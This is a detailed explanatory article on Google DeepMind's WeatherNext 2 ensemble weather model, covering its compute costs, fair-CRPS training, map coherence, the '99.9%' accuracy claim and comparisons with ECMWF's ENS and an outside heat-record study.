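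Each forward pass of WeatherNext 2 moves one ensemble member forward by six hours, so 64 members need 3,840 passes to cover 15 days. GenCast needs 39 passes for a single step. Google is wrong to say in its developer documentation that WeatherNext 2 generates a full 64-member ensemble "in a single forward pass". The software can process several members together as a batch, but each one still needs its own calculation, and a batch of 64 would take about 3.2 terabytes of memory. Even that batch would advance the forecast by only one step, using only one of the four networks.

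The comparison with physics-based forecasting is harder to check. Google says a physics-based forecast takes hours on a supercomputer, but it did not name the model, the machine or the number of processors, so no one can calculate a reliable ratio. ECMWF's model is also more detailed, with about 60 times as many grid points as WeatherNext 2, which has 13.5 million across its 13 pressure levels. A learned forecast clearly takes much less computation, but part of the difference comes from its coarser output.

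WeatherNext 2 took more computation to train than its predecessor, GenCast. Alet and colleagues report that each of its four networks trained for about three days and used about 490 TPU-days, or about 1,960 in total, where one TPU-day is one chip working for a day. The cyclone version used about 560 TPU-days per network. GenCast trained for about five days on 32 chips, or roughly 160 TPU-days.

WeatherNext 2 therefore used about 12 times as much chip time in training as GenCast, although the chips were not all of the same type. It uses about seven minutes less chip time than GenCast to produce each member. Google starts a new 64-member forecast four times a day, and at that rate the savings would take about four years to add up to the extra 1,800 TPU-days of training. This comparison leaves out the gain in accuracy that the extra training also brought. For an ensemble of this size, the main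 practical gain is that forecasts arrive sooner or need fewer chips at once, rather than that Google uses less computing overall. With 1,000 members four times a day, the savings would match the extra training time in about three months.

### Why the ensemble sizes differ

Google can choose how many members to produce, and it has used different numbers for different purposes:

| Use | Members | Members from each network |
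|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests in the 2025 paper | 56 | 14 |
| Published WeatherNext 2 forecasts | 64 | 16, if divided equally |
| Cyclone forecasts, 2025 | 50 | 12 or 13 |
| Large cyclone ensemble, 2026 | 1,000 | 250 |

To make a 50-member cyclone ensemble, Alet and colleagues first run 16 members from each of the four networks, using 64 chips in parallel. They then keep 13 members from two of the networks and 12 from the other two. Google DeepMind notes that 50 members matched the size of global physics-based ensembles.

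For the large version, they run another 240 members from each network on 256 chips, bringing the total to 1,024, from which they select 1,000. At a minute per member, the additional runs would take about four minutes. The whole set takes about 17 hours of chip time, compared with about 137 for the same number of GenCast members. Few users could match that speed, and a referee of the cyclone paper asked Alet and colleagues to specify the hardware because most readers lack such resources.

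The model can produce the "hundreds of possible scenarios" that Google advertised in November 2025, but the ready-made forecasts contain 64. WeatherNext 3 forecasts also contain 64, according to Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather*. Anyone with enough computing power can generate hundreds of WeatherNext 2 scenarios from the released weights by drawing more random numbers.

Extra members improve the ensemble's estimate of the uncertainty within each network more than its estimate of the uncertainty between networks. The ensemble's total variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the average variance within each network plus the variance between the networks' average forecasts. Suppose the four networks predict average temperatures of 14, 15, 15 and 16 degrees for a town, and the members from each network have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The variance within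 the networks is 4 and the variance between them is 0.5, for a total of 4.5. With 1,000 members instead of 64, forecasters can estimate these quantities more precisely and see more of the rare outcomes. But the variance between networks is still based on only four networks, and if all four have learned the same mistake, it will affect all 1,000 members.

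## How the model is trained, and why its weather maps hang together

Google trained all four networks to minimise the same measure of error, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). CRPS measures how far a probability forecast for a single quantity, such as the temperature in one town, was from what happened. Google scored each place and variable separately during training, yet the maps contain fronts, storms and winds that mostly fit together. Alet and colleagues have proposed an explanation but have not proved it.

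### The score

For a forecast that assigns a probability to every possible temperature, the definition is:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^{2}\,dz$$

Here y is the temperature that occurred, and F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z. The last term is 1 if z is at or above y, and 0 otherwise. The formula squares the difference between F(z) and this term at every possible threshold z and adds up the results. If the forecast gave a 70% chance of at most 22 degrees and the true temperature was 20, the contribution at 22 degrees is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If a forecast gives a single temperature with certainty, its CRPS equals its absolute error, so predicting 22 degrees when the true temperature is 20 scores 2.

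An ensemble supplies a handful of values instead of a full set of probabilities. For N members, Alet and colleagues use an estimate called the fair CRPS:

$$\mathrm{fCRPS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x^{i}-y|-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}|x^{i}-x^{j}|$$

Here xⁱ is the value that member i predicts, and the second sum includes each pair of members once. The first part is the average distance between the members and the truth. The second part, which lowers the score, is half the average distance between two different members. During training the network makes only two forecasts from each starting point, and the formula becomes:

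$$\mathrm{fCRPS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|x^{1}-y|+|x^{2}-y|-|x^{1}-x^{2}|\bigr)$$

With a true temperature of 20 degrees, three possible pairs score as follows:

| Members | Average error | Half the distance between members | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 22 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 21 and 23 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 and 23 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The pair 18 and 23 has the largest average error but the best score, because the score for two members is zero whenever the truth lies between them. Otherwise, the score is the distance from the truth to the nearer member. A pair at 0 and 40 degrees would also score zero, so a network might seem able to do well by making its forecasts as different as possible.

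This fails over many cases, because the software draws the random numbers for each member separately and the network cannot deliberately put one member on each side of the truth. Suppose that the same conditions lead to 18 degrees half the time and 22 degrees the other half. Three networks might respond like this:

| What each member predicts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always 20 | 2 |
| 18 or 22, with equal chances | 1 |
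| 14 or 26, with equal chances | 3 |

The two members from the network that predicts 18 or 22 differ half the time and score 0. A quarter of the time both are right, which also scores 0, and a quarter of the time both are wrong by 4 degrees, which scores 4, so the average score is 1. The network that predicts 14 or 26 also scores 0 when its members differ. But when they agree, they miss by 4 or 8 degrees, so its average score is 3. A network gets the lowest average score by giving each outcome its true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

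The word "fair" refers to a correction for the number of ensemble members, N. The ordinary formula averages the distances between members, but it divides by N² where the fair version divides by N(N−1). In effect, the ordinary average includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero. With two members, this halves the part of the formula that favours spread. If the real outcomes followed a bell curve, a network trained this way with two members would score best with only about 38% of the correct spread.

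The fair version also has a weakness: if one of two members matches the truth exactly, the score is zero whatever the other predicts. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes an AI ensemble from ECMWF, introduces an "almost fair" CRPS to avoid this kind of failure. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) lists both versions as typical choices for ensembles that need only one network pass per member.

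A referee of the cyclone paper asked why Google trained with just two members. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, Alet and colleagues reply that two is the minimum for the fair score and is enough to move the parameters in the right direction on average. More members would make each adjustment less noisy, but with four per example, the same chips could cover only half as many past dates, and they found the extra dates more useful.

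### Four stages of training

The final measure of error is a weighted average of the fair CRPS over all places, variables and pressure levels. Training reduces it in four stages:

| Stage | Data | Grid spacing | Forecast step | Parameter updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA5 | 1 degree | 12 hours | 400,000 |
| 2 | ERA5 | 1 degree | 6 hours | 100,000 |
| 3 | ERA5 | 0.25 degrees | 6 hours | 32,000 |
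| 4 | HRES-fc0 | 0.25 degrees | 6 hours, in rollouts of one to eight steps | 18,000 |

Each training update adjusts the network's parameters once, based on its forecasts for 64 past examples. About 91% of the updates use the 1-degree grid, which takes much less computation because it has one-sixteenth as many points as the full grid. The coarser grid is enough for the network to learn how large weather systems develop, and it needs relatively few updates at full resolution to add the detail.

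The same parameters work on both grids because the network applies them identically at every point. Only the mesh has to change, from 10,242 points in the first two stages to 40,962 afterwards. The finer grid has 16 times as many points but the mesh only four times as many, so each mesh point receives about four times as many messages from the grid. Alet and colleagues divide the sum of those messages by four, which keeps the values inside the network at the scale it was trained on.

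The ERA5 data run from January 1979 to January 2018 and contain about 57,000 states, one every six hours. The first three stages use 34 million examples, so the network trains on each state hundreds of times. With so much repetition, it can overfit, which means memorising details of past weather that will not recur. Alet and colleagues saw signs of overfitting as they made the network larger, and they halved the weight of geopotential in the training score to limit it.

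In the fourth stage, Alet and colleagues trained the 2025 paper's model on HRES-fc0 data up to the end of 2022 and kept 2023 for testing. Precipitation data still came from ERA5 because HRES-fc0 has no usable rainfall totals. By the end of training, the maximum learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments to the model, had fallen to a thousandth of its value in the first stage.

### Training on its own forecasts

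In the first three stages, the network always starts from ERA5 states. In a real forecast, it mostly starts from its own predictions, which contain small flaws. A network that hasn't been trained on such flaws may make them worse at every step.

The fourth stage therefore includes rollouts of up to eight steps, or two days. The computer calculates the score at every step, averages the results and adjusts the parameters to account for how each step affects later ones. If a flaw in the state at hour 6 causes a poor wind forecast at hour 48, the adjustment can correct that earlier flaw. The rollouts lengthen gradually, with 8,000 updates on single steps, 4,000 on two steps, and 1,000 on each length from three to eight.

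All the steps in a rollout count equally. A referee asked whether the later ones should count for less, especially as the network makes only two forecasts per example in training. Alet and colleagues answer in the *Peer Review File* that the network has already done most of its training on single steps by then, and that equal weights help it cope with lead times beyond those it trains on. (Their reply puts the longest rollout at three days, but eight steps of six hours make two.)

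Rollout training also seems to prevent a rare but serious failure. When Alet and colleagues tested versions trained only on single steps, roughly 0.1% of forecasts at 15 days had broken down into maps full of artefacts that no real atmosphere could produce. They found no such failures in models trained on rollouts.

A failure rate of 0.1% would be hard to notice in an ensemble of 50, but an ensemble of 1,000 would contain about one broken forecast each time. Forecasters run large ensembles to find rare extremes, and a broken member could be mistaken for one. The 0.1% figure is only a rough estimate. It comes from a search that Alet and colleagues describe as ad hoc, in which they picked out forecasts with unusual errors, biases or spectra and inspected them by eye.

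Each training run begins from a random seed, a number that determines its random choices, including the starting parameters. During development, one seed led to a network that produced a number of unstable forecasts for 2022, the year Google used to check the model before the final test. Alet and colleagues noticed the problem in the average spectra of the forecasts, discarded the network and trained a replacement from a different seed. Anyone who retrains the model on newer data would need to repeat this check, because the design and training schedule do not guarantee a stable network.

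### Correct odds for each place, wrong odds for the whole

The marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one quantity at one place. The joint distribution also describes how values vary together across quantities and places. CRPS scores only the marginals, and many different joint distributions can have the same marginals.

Suppose two wind farms each have a 50% chance of producing 100 megawatts (MW) tomorrow and a 50% chance of producing nothing. If one large storm will either reach both or miss both, their combined output will be 0 or 200 MW. If their winds are unrelated, it could be 0, 100 or 200. If a narrow band of wind will cross one farm or the other, the total will certainly be 100. A grid operator who needs at least 100 MW faces very different risks:

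| How the forecast makes the farms vary | Chance of less than 100 MW in total | Average CRPS at each farm | Average CRPS for the total, if a storm really affects both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 50% | 25 MW | 50 MW |
| Independently | 25% | 25 MW | 62.5 MW |
| In opposite directions | 0% | 25 MW | 100 MW |

The score at each farm is 25 MW in every row, so training on those scores alone would not steer a network toward the correct forecast. Only the score for the total differs, and WeatherNext 2's training never calculates it.

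The same problem arises between variables. Suppose a passing front will bring a wind of 10 metres per second, blowing either due east or due north. A forecast that gave the right odds for the eastward and northward parts separately, but combined them at random, would sometimes predict no wind and sometimes a wind of 14 metres per second blowing towards the north-east.

Alet and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their extreme example, a separate model predicts the weather at each location. Each model could have the best possible CRPS, yet together they would contain no information about how the locations are related. *STIPP* (2026), which describes a forecasting method for the French Alps, also notes that training on marginals has no fundamental guarantee of capturing such relationships, but adds that there is mounting evidence of good performance in weather forecasting.

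### Thirty-two random numbers for the whole map

Alet and colleagues think the model's weather maps are coherent because randomness enters the network through the same 32 random numbers, which affect all 87 million output values.

The network could make two wind farms vary independently only by tying them to different random numbers. It could do this for a few pairs of places, but it has only 32 numbers for more than a million grid points, so most places must vary with others in some pattern. Alet and colleagues "speculate" that the easiest way for the network to score well everywhere at once is to learn the patterns that real weather follows, though they say this is an intuition and not a guarantee.

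Their reasoning explains more easily why places are linked than why the links are correct. A single random number could also make the two farms vary in opposite directions, and their separate scores would be just as good. Alet and colleagues also point to the network's design, which applies the same calculation everywhere. Two farms under the same storm have similar numbers inside the network, so a random change that strengthens the wind at one tends to strengthen it at the other. To make them move in opposite directions, the network would have to learn an extra distinction between them that doesn't improve its score.

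ECMWF's model in *AIFS-CRPS* also receives random numbers through its normalisation layers, but each location gets different ones. Alet and colleagues say that this adds fine-grained noise to the forecast. In the *Peer Review File*, they report informally that independent noise in a network's inputs or outputs tended to produce small-scale artefacts in their own work too, and that ECMWF's researchers needed a filter to suppress such artefacts. WeatherNext 2 doesn't need this filter because it uses the same noise everywhere.

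Noise that varies by location can still work well. ECMWF's model, which uses such noise, outperformed the centre's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes a later version, AIFS-ENS, as combining noise generated by diffusion on a sphere with a CRPS whose weights vary by location and spatial scale.

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) offers further evidence that a model doesn't need so few random numbers. It adds a spectral term to the CRPS, so that the loss scores the patterns in a map at each spatial scale as well as the values at each point. With this term, training was stable with a large number of random inputs. The result does not contradict the explanation by Alet and colleagues, because the spectral term directly penalises maps with the wrong structure. There are therefore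 at least two ways to get coherent maps, either by limiting the number of random inputs or by scoring the maps' spatial structure.

### Do the maps hold together?

Alet and colleagues tested the model's joint distribution against GenCast's in three ways. GenCast is a demanding baseline for these tests because it is trained directly to model the joint distribution of the whole next state.

The researchers took the average value in each region of a forecast map and calculated its CRPS, just as one could score the total output of the two wind farms. They then did the same with the maximum value, and repeated both tests for regions from 120 to 3,828 km across. WeatherNext 2's method, FGN, scored 8.7% better than GenCast on averages and 7.5% better on maximums. It beat GenCast in 99.9% of combinations of variable, level, lead time and region size for averages, and in 99% for maximums. Its advantage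 shrank as the lead time approached 15 days.

FGN improves on GenCast by an average of 6.5% for single locations, and its advantage grew when the researchers combined locations. The advantage should have shrunk if FGN had made each location's forecast more accurate at the expense of the relationships between locations.

The researchers compared FGN with GenCast on two quantities calculated from combinations of variables. FGN's forecasts of wind speed, calculated from the eastward and northward winds, were 4.8% better on average. Its forecasts of the difference in geopotential between 300 and 500 hPa were 7.8% better. This difference corresponds to the thickness of the layer of air between those levels, which depends on the air's temperature and is important for tropical cyclones. At short lead times, the improvements were as large as 10.4% for wind speed and 15.6% for thickness, but they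 fell to 1–2% at long ones.

These two tests are indirect. A model that predicts each wind component more accurately will usually predict wind speed more accurately too, even if it is no better at relating the components to each other. A referee of the cyclone paper made a similar point, noting that statisticians can measure the dependence between variables directly. The results show that FGN's combined forecasts are more useful than GenCast's, but not how much of the improvement comes from better joint structure.

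**Spectra.** A power spectrum shows how much waves of each length contribute to the variation in a map. Blurring smooths away sharp features such as fronts, which leaves too little variation at short wavelengths. FGN's spectra generally match those of ECMWF's analyses, even 15 days ahead, for quantities such as surface temperature and humidity at 700 hPa. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* reports that models trained with CRPS tend to have too little fine detail. FGN, by contrast, sometimes has slightly too much, most clearly in smooth fields such as geopotential at 500 hPa. Matching spectra is a limited test, because a spectrum describes the size of the features in a map but not whether they are in sensible places.

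### Results from smaller versions

To separate the effect of the training score from the full model's other advantages over GenCast, Alet and colleagues tested the reduced version, with one network of GenCast's size and 12-hour steps, both with and without rollout training:

| Version | Rollout training | Targets on which it matched or beat GenCast | Average improvement in CRPS | Largest improvement |
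|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | None | 91% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Reduced | Up to 8 steps | 99.8% | 4% | 11.5% |
| Full model | Up to 8 steps | 99.9% | 6.5% | 18% |

A target here is one variable at one level and one lead time. On this measure, rollout training accounts for about a third of the reduced model's advantage over GenCast.

The reduced version without rollouts provides the best evidence about joint structure. Rollout training could indirectly favor coherent maps, because an incoherent map at hour 6 would lead to worse scores at hours 12 and 18. Single-step training lacks this effect, yet the reduced version still generally outperformed GenCast on the regional scores and the combinations of variables. Training on separate scores, one step at a time, was therefore enough to produce maps with much of the right structure.

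All of these versions use the same number of random numbers, so they do not test the proposed explanation itself. A more direct experiment would train the same network with, for example, 8, 32 and 1,000 random numbers and compare the regional scores. If the explanation is right, the scores should eventually get worse as the number rises.

Other researchers have had some success with the same approach. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a weather model that also uses the fair CRPS and a single random perturbation for the whole map. Its designers got the best results by adding the noise in a different part of the network, which suggests that the method does not depend on the particular layers Google chose. This result does not show how few random numbers are necessary.

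### Honeycomb patterns

The most visible flaw in the maps is a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues show an example in a 15-day forecast of humidity at 300 hPa, about 9 km up. The pattern tends to appear in quantities that vary over short distances and have a low weight in the training score, particularly humidity high in the atmosphere. Small errors in such quantities have little effect on the score, so training does little to remove them.

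Smoother fields have a related flaw that isn't visible on a map. The spectrum of geopotential at 500 hPa has a small spike at wavelengths of around 100 km, close to the distance between neighbouring rows of mesh points. The spike is orders of magnitude smaller than the main variations in the field, so it would make little difference to someone reading a value off the map. It could matter to a researcher calculating how sharply the field changes from one grid point to the next, because that calculation emphasises short wavelengths.

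Alet and colleagues suggest that the honeycomb may be a side effect of using so few random numbers. With too few, the network may have to link neighbouring points that vary separately in reality. They propose using slightly more, which might remove the pattern and still encourage coherent maps, but they don't report trying this.

### A referee's doubts

A *Nature* referee reviewing WeatherNext Cyclones was not convinced that good scores at individual points would lead to physically realistic maps. The doubt applies equally to WeatherNext 2, because Hugging Face's guide to running the released weights, *WeatherNext Cyclones*, describes the two architectures as identical, and Alet and colleagues found that adding storm records to the training made almost no difference to forecasts of ordinary weather variables.

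According to the *Peer Review File*, the referee thought the system could be "well-calibrated pointwise yet still distort" the structures that drive atmospheric circulation. The possible distortions listed in the review include wrong amounts of variation at different scales, false links between distant regions, and winds out of balance with the pressure field. The referee also suspected that forecasts made by perturbing a network's parameters might drift away from realistic weather in long rollouts, even if their early scores were good.

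Alet and colleagues responded by adding tests of the cyclone model's regional scores, wind speed, thickness and spectra. The results were close to those of the 2025 paper. The cyclone model beat GenCast in every combination for regional averages and in 99% of combinations for regional maximums. The researchers also added a note about minor artefacts, which they accept violate the true spatial structure.

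They also offered evidence from cyclone forecasts that the model's weather maps are physically consistent. The cyclone model predicts each storm's position directly, but researchers can also find storms in its weather maps with TempestExtremes, a program that looks for a centre of low pressure with warm air high above it and follows both from one map to the next. The program's position errors closely matched those of the model's direct predictions. If pressure and temperature had varied independently, the program would have lost track of many storms.

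This is good evidence for tropical cyclones, where the pressure and temperature patterns are strong and distinctive, but weaker evidence for the rest of the atmosphere. The referee had asked about the balance between wind and pressure and about links between distant regions, but the reply does not describe a general test of either.

Alet and colleagues called the outcome "a surprising result" and said that fully investigating why the method works was outside the scope of the paper. They reported that the model was consistently stable for 15 days and left longer rollouts to future work. The referee replied that the revisions had mostly addressed the concerns.

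## What the 99.9 percent figure measures

Google's claim that WeatherNext 2 surpasses its previous model on 99.9% of variables and lead times comes from a test on the weather of 2023. Alet and colleagues compared the two models on many targets, each one variable at one level and lead time. The figure is the share of targets on which WeatherNext 2 had the lower average error, and it doesn't cover comparisons with any other model. On those targets, its error was 6.5% lower on average.

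### The test on 2023

Alet and colleagues used 2022 data to check the model during development and froze the design before testing it on 2023. Had they tried many designs on 2023 and kept the best scorer, its results would have partly reflected luck in that year.

The researchers compared WeatherNext 2 with WeatherNext Gen, which Google had adjusted on data up to the start of 2023. The design is a fair comparison of these two models because each produced 56 ensemble members and started from HRES-fc0 four times a day, at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC. The researchers also scored both against HRES-fc0.

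The researchers used the ordinary CRPS here, although they had trained the networks on the fair version. The fair formula assumes that members are independent draws, and taking exactly 14 from each of WeatherNext 2's four networks breaks that assumption. Since both ensembles had 56 members, the choice favours neither ensemble.

### How a year of forecasts becomes one cell

The researchers present the results as a scorecard, a grid with a row for each variable at each level and a column for each lead time. To fill in each cell, they calculated the CRPS at every point on the map for every forecast in the year, averaged the scores for each model, and took the percentage difference between the two averages. With about 1,460 starts and 1,038,240 grid points, each average covers about 1.5 billion scores. A cell is blue if WeatherNext 2 did better and red if GenCast did. Hatching marks differences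 that could be due to chance.

The scorecard has 44 rows. Forty cover five quantities (temperature, humidity, geopotential and the two horizontal winds) at eight pressure levels, and the other four cover surface quantities (temperature at 2 metres, the two winds at 10 metres and sea-level pressure). GenCast forecasts only in 12-hour steps, so the two models share 30 lead times. The scorecard therefore has 1,320 cells, and 99.9% corresponds to all but one of them.

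"99.9% of variables" is therefore a slight overstatement. The scorecard omits 40 of the 84 maps that the network in the paper predicts at each step: vertical air motion at all 13 levels, the other five quantities at five levels each, sea surface temperature, and precipitation. Alet and colleagues left precipitation out of their main figures because they doubted the data they would have scored it against.

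### How large the improvement is

The average improvement in CRPS is 6.5%, and the largest in any cell is 18%. If GenCast's CRPS for a temperature forecast were 1 degree, a 6.5% improvement would lower it to 0.935 degrees.

Alet and colleagues also scored the ensemble mean, which is the average of all 56 members' forecasts. They used the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. WeatherNext 2 had a lower error in every cell, by 5.8% on average and by 18% at most.

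One way to judge these percentages is to convert them into lead time. Rasp and colleagues estimate that an improvement of about 5% in upper-air forecasts adds six hours, so the better model is as accurate at 126 hours, for example, as the older one was at 120. By that rule, 6.5% adds about eight hours. The same researchers note that forecasting has traditionally gained about one day of lead time per decade, so eight hours is roughly three years of progress at that rate. That is a substantial gain for one new model, but much smaller than a reader might expect from "99.9%".

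The count of wins is a poor measure of how much better the model is, because a small, consistent advantage is enough to win nearly every cell. The reduced version of the model, only 4% better than GenCast on average, already matched or beat it on 99.8% of targets. Results in neighbouring cells are also closely related. A model that is better at temperature at 850 hPa on day five will almost certainly be better at 925 hPa half a day later, so the 1,319 wins are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be.

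Google's documentation, *WeatherNext evaluations*, puts the improvement over WeatherNext Gen at "around 10-20%", a larger figure than the paper's, without specifying a measure or year. The top of that range is higher than the largest gain in the paper. Some quantities do improve by 10%, but 6.5% is the better figure for the model as a whole.

### Two ways to misread it

In its documentation, Google describes WeatherNext 2 as "delivering superior accuracy across 99.9% of target variables and lead times". The figure is the share of combinations of variable and lead time for which WeatherNext 2 was more accurate than the model it was compared with. It does not measure how often a forecast is right, and a poor model could get the same figure if it were compared with a slightly worse one.

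Each cell is an average over a year and the whole globe, so the figure also doesn't mean that WeatherNext 2 gives the better forecast 99.9% of the time. Suppose that over 100 days in one town, one model's error is 0.5 degrees smaller than the other's on 60 days and 0.4 degrees larger on the other 40. Its error is 0.14 degrees smaller on average, so it would win the cell despite giving the worse forecast on 40% of days. Alet and colleagues do not report how often WeatherNext 2 gives the better forecast for a particular place and day.

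WeatherNext 2 beats the physics-based ENS on nearly all yearly averages, but ENS can still forecast a single event better. One example is the European heatwave of July 2022, when England first passed 40 °C. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, compared forecasts of it from WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark that Google Research and ECMWF developed. ENS was clearly better at forecasting the average temperature over England and northern France one to five days ahead, with a CRPS of 0.33 degrees against 0.52 for WeatherNext 2.

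### Calibration and the value of a warning

Forecasters check calibration with the spread-skill ratio, which is the typical spread of the members divided by the typical error of their average. If the members typically differ from their average by 1.6 degrees and the average is typically off by 2 degrees, the ratio is 0.8 and the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above 1 means it is underconfident.

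WeatherNext 2's ratio stayed very close to 1 at all lead times for the variables Alet and colleagues plotted. GenCast's was slightly worse over the first five to seven days. Part of that gap may come from GenCast's adjustment to HRES-fc0, because the researchers note that the operational GenCast is slightly less well calibrated than the original.

Google Research's *FAQ* for WeatherBench 2 points out that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable ensemble. An ensemble that was too wide in calm weather and too narrow before storms could still have an average ratio of 1.

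Users also need to know whether a forecast would lead them to better decisions. Relative economic value (REV) measures this for someone who must choose whether to pay for protection. Take a port that can secure its cranes for £10,000 and will lose £100,000 if a storm arrives when it hasn't. Storms come on 5 days in 100. With a calibrated forecast, the port should prepare whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%, the ratio of the cost to the loss. Over 100 days, its choices might work out like this:

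| How the port decides | Days it prepares | Storms it is unprepared for | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prepares | 100 | 0 | £1,000,000 |
| Never prepares | 0 | 5 | £500,000 |
| Uses the forecast | 12 | 1 | £220,000 |
| Knows the future | 5 | 0 | £50,000 |

If the port knew only how common storms are, its best policy would be never to prepare. REV is the share of the possible saving that the forecast delivers:

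$$\mathrm{REV}=\frac{E_{\text{climate}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climate}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}=\frac{500{,}000-220{,}000}{500{,}000-50{,}000}\approx 0.62$$

Each E is the total cost under one policy. A REV of 1 means the forecast is perfect, and 0 means it is no more useful than the long-run average. REV also depends on the user. If securing the cranes cost £60,000, the port should wait for a 60% chance before acting, and a forecast's skill at detecting faint early signs would be worth less to it. Alet and colleagues therefore calculated REV across a range of cost-to-loss ratios.

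They did this for several thresholds, up to the 99.99th percentile for heat and wind. For wind at 10 metres, WeatherNext 2 had a higher value than GenCast at one, five and seven days ahead. For heat at 2 metres, the two models were level. Google's improvement in average accuracy did not bring a matching improvement in warnings of the most extreme heat.

The 99.99th percentile test is better understood as a test of near-record weather for the place and season. The researchers set a separate threshold for each grid point, month and time of day, using 24 years of ERA5. Each threshold is therefore based on about 720 past values, too few to locate a one-in-10,000 event, so it is practically the highest of them. In a stable climate, a new value would exceed it about once in 700 times rather than once in 10,000.

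### The comparison with ENS

Google's headline compares WeatherNext 2 with GenCast and not with ENS. GenCast had earned its place as the model to beat by outperforming ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets in the version of its paper published in *Nature*. (The 97.4% given earlier comes from the 2023 preprint.)

A weakness of that result is that Google scored GenCast against ERA5, which was also GenCast's starting data, but scored ENS against HRES-fc0. ERA5 draws on observations from up to nine hours after the moment it describes, compared with three hours for HRES-fc0. Cheon's figures for 2020 show how much the choice of data can matter. Measured against ERA5, the original GenCast had a CRPS of 0.21 degrees for surface temperature one day ahead, but the operational version, which starts from HRES-fc0, had 0.40, the same as ENS. By day ten the two versions were much closer, at 0.83 and 0.91.

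In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Alet and colleagues repeated the comparison under operational conditions and added WeatherNext 2. They scored all three models against HRES-fc0 for 2023, using the two daily starts for which ENS data are public. ECMWF refined the grid of ENS from 0.2 to 0.1 degrees on 27 June of that year, so they also split the results at that date:

| Comparison with ENS | Share of targets won | Average improvement in CRPS | Largest improvement |
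|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast, all of 2023 | 96.5% | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| WeatherNext 2, all of 2023 | 99.3% | 10.8% | 27.7% |
| WeatherNext 2, before the upgrade | 99.5% | 12.0% | 30.6% |
| WeatherNext 2, after the upgrade | 99.2% | 9.7% | 26.5% |

WeatherNext 2 was compared with ENS directly, so its superiority does not have to be inferred from GenCast's record. The direct result is also consistent with the other two, since a 4.7% improvement followed by a 6.5% improvement comes to 10.9%. GenCast was weak against ENS at short lead times, but WeatherNext 2 was not.

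The margin was smaller after the upgrade. The finer grid probably explains some of this, but the two periods also cover different seasons. ECMWF has upgraded its system again since 2023, most recently in May 2026, so the margin over the current ENS may not be 10.8%.

All of these scores use an analysis as the truth. Google Research says in its FAQ that analyses represent large-scale weather well, but that near the ground they can differ more from observations. Google also trained WeatherNext 2 on HRES-fc0, so the model could learn that dataset's peculiarities and score better by reproducing them.

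### An outside test on heat

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues at Leipzig and Exeter tested this for one variable, temperature at 2 metres over land, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026). They compared forecasts for 2022, up to five days ahead. They included both the raw ENS and a version with a standard statistical correction based on its past errors, since weather services seldom issue raw output.

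They paid particular attention to records, which they defined as temperatures above the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. For these they used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for a record and 0 for none. A forecast of 30% before a record scores 0.49, and lower is better. The first two columns of results are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers all lead times:

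| Forecast | Improvement over raw ENS in CRPS | Improvement over raw ENS in Brier score for records | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ENS | – | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected ENS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext Gen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

Measured by CRPS, WeatherNext 2 was about 10% better than WeatherNext Gen on everyday temperature. Its lead on records was only about 4%, which agrees with Google's finding that the two models give similar value for extreme heat. Correcting ENS with simple statistics closed more than half of its CRPS gap with WeatherNext 2, and almost all of the gap in the share of records missed by the whole ensemble. A weather service that already corrects its forecasts would therefore gain less from switching to WeatherNext 2 than the comparison with raw ENS implies.

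WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as it predicted, compared with 1.48 times as often as raw ENS predicted. WeatherNext 2 also remained reliable when its ensemble members' forecasts differed widely, while WeatherNext Gen was slightly overconfident in such cases. This partly addresses the concern that errors in opposite directions could cancel out and give an average ratio of 1.

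The results were less clear when Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead of HRES-fc0. The two datasets shared only 317,268 record-breaking cases in 2022, out of 795,818 in HRES-fc0 and 622,799 in ERA5. With ERA5, ENS had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours and the AI models did at 84 hours. The AI models also lost much of their advantage in mountainous areas, because they had learned fine temperature patterns from HRES-fc0 that ERA5 smooths out.

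Measured against observations from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 still beat ENS on records, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, but this advantage is smaller than the one measured against HRES-fc0. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records entirely, meaning every member was too cool, compared with 62–63% for ENS.

Wessel and colleagues also looked at the July 2022 heatwave. In London, the HRES-fc0 temperature was higher than every ENS member predicted 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave temperatures near it a substantial probability. In Cheon's regional average, ENS had done better. The two studies used different areas, lead times and reference data, and results from a single heatwave can favor either ENS or the AI models.

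Google had used data from 2022 to guide the design of WeatherNext 2, so the model may do slightly better on that year than on other years. ENS also ran on its older, coarser grid in 2022.

### Other AI models

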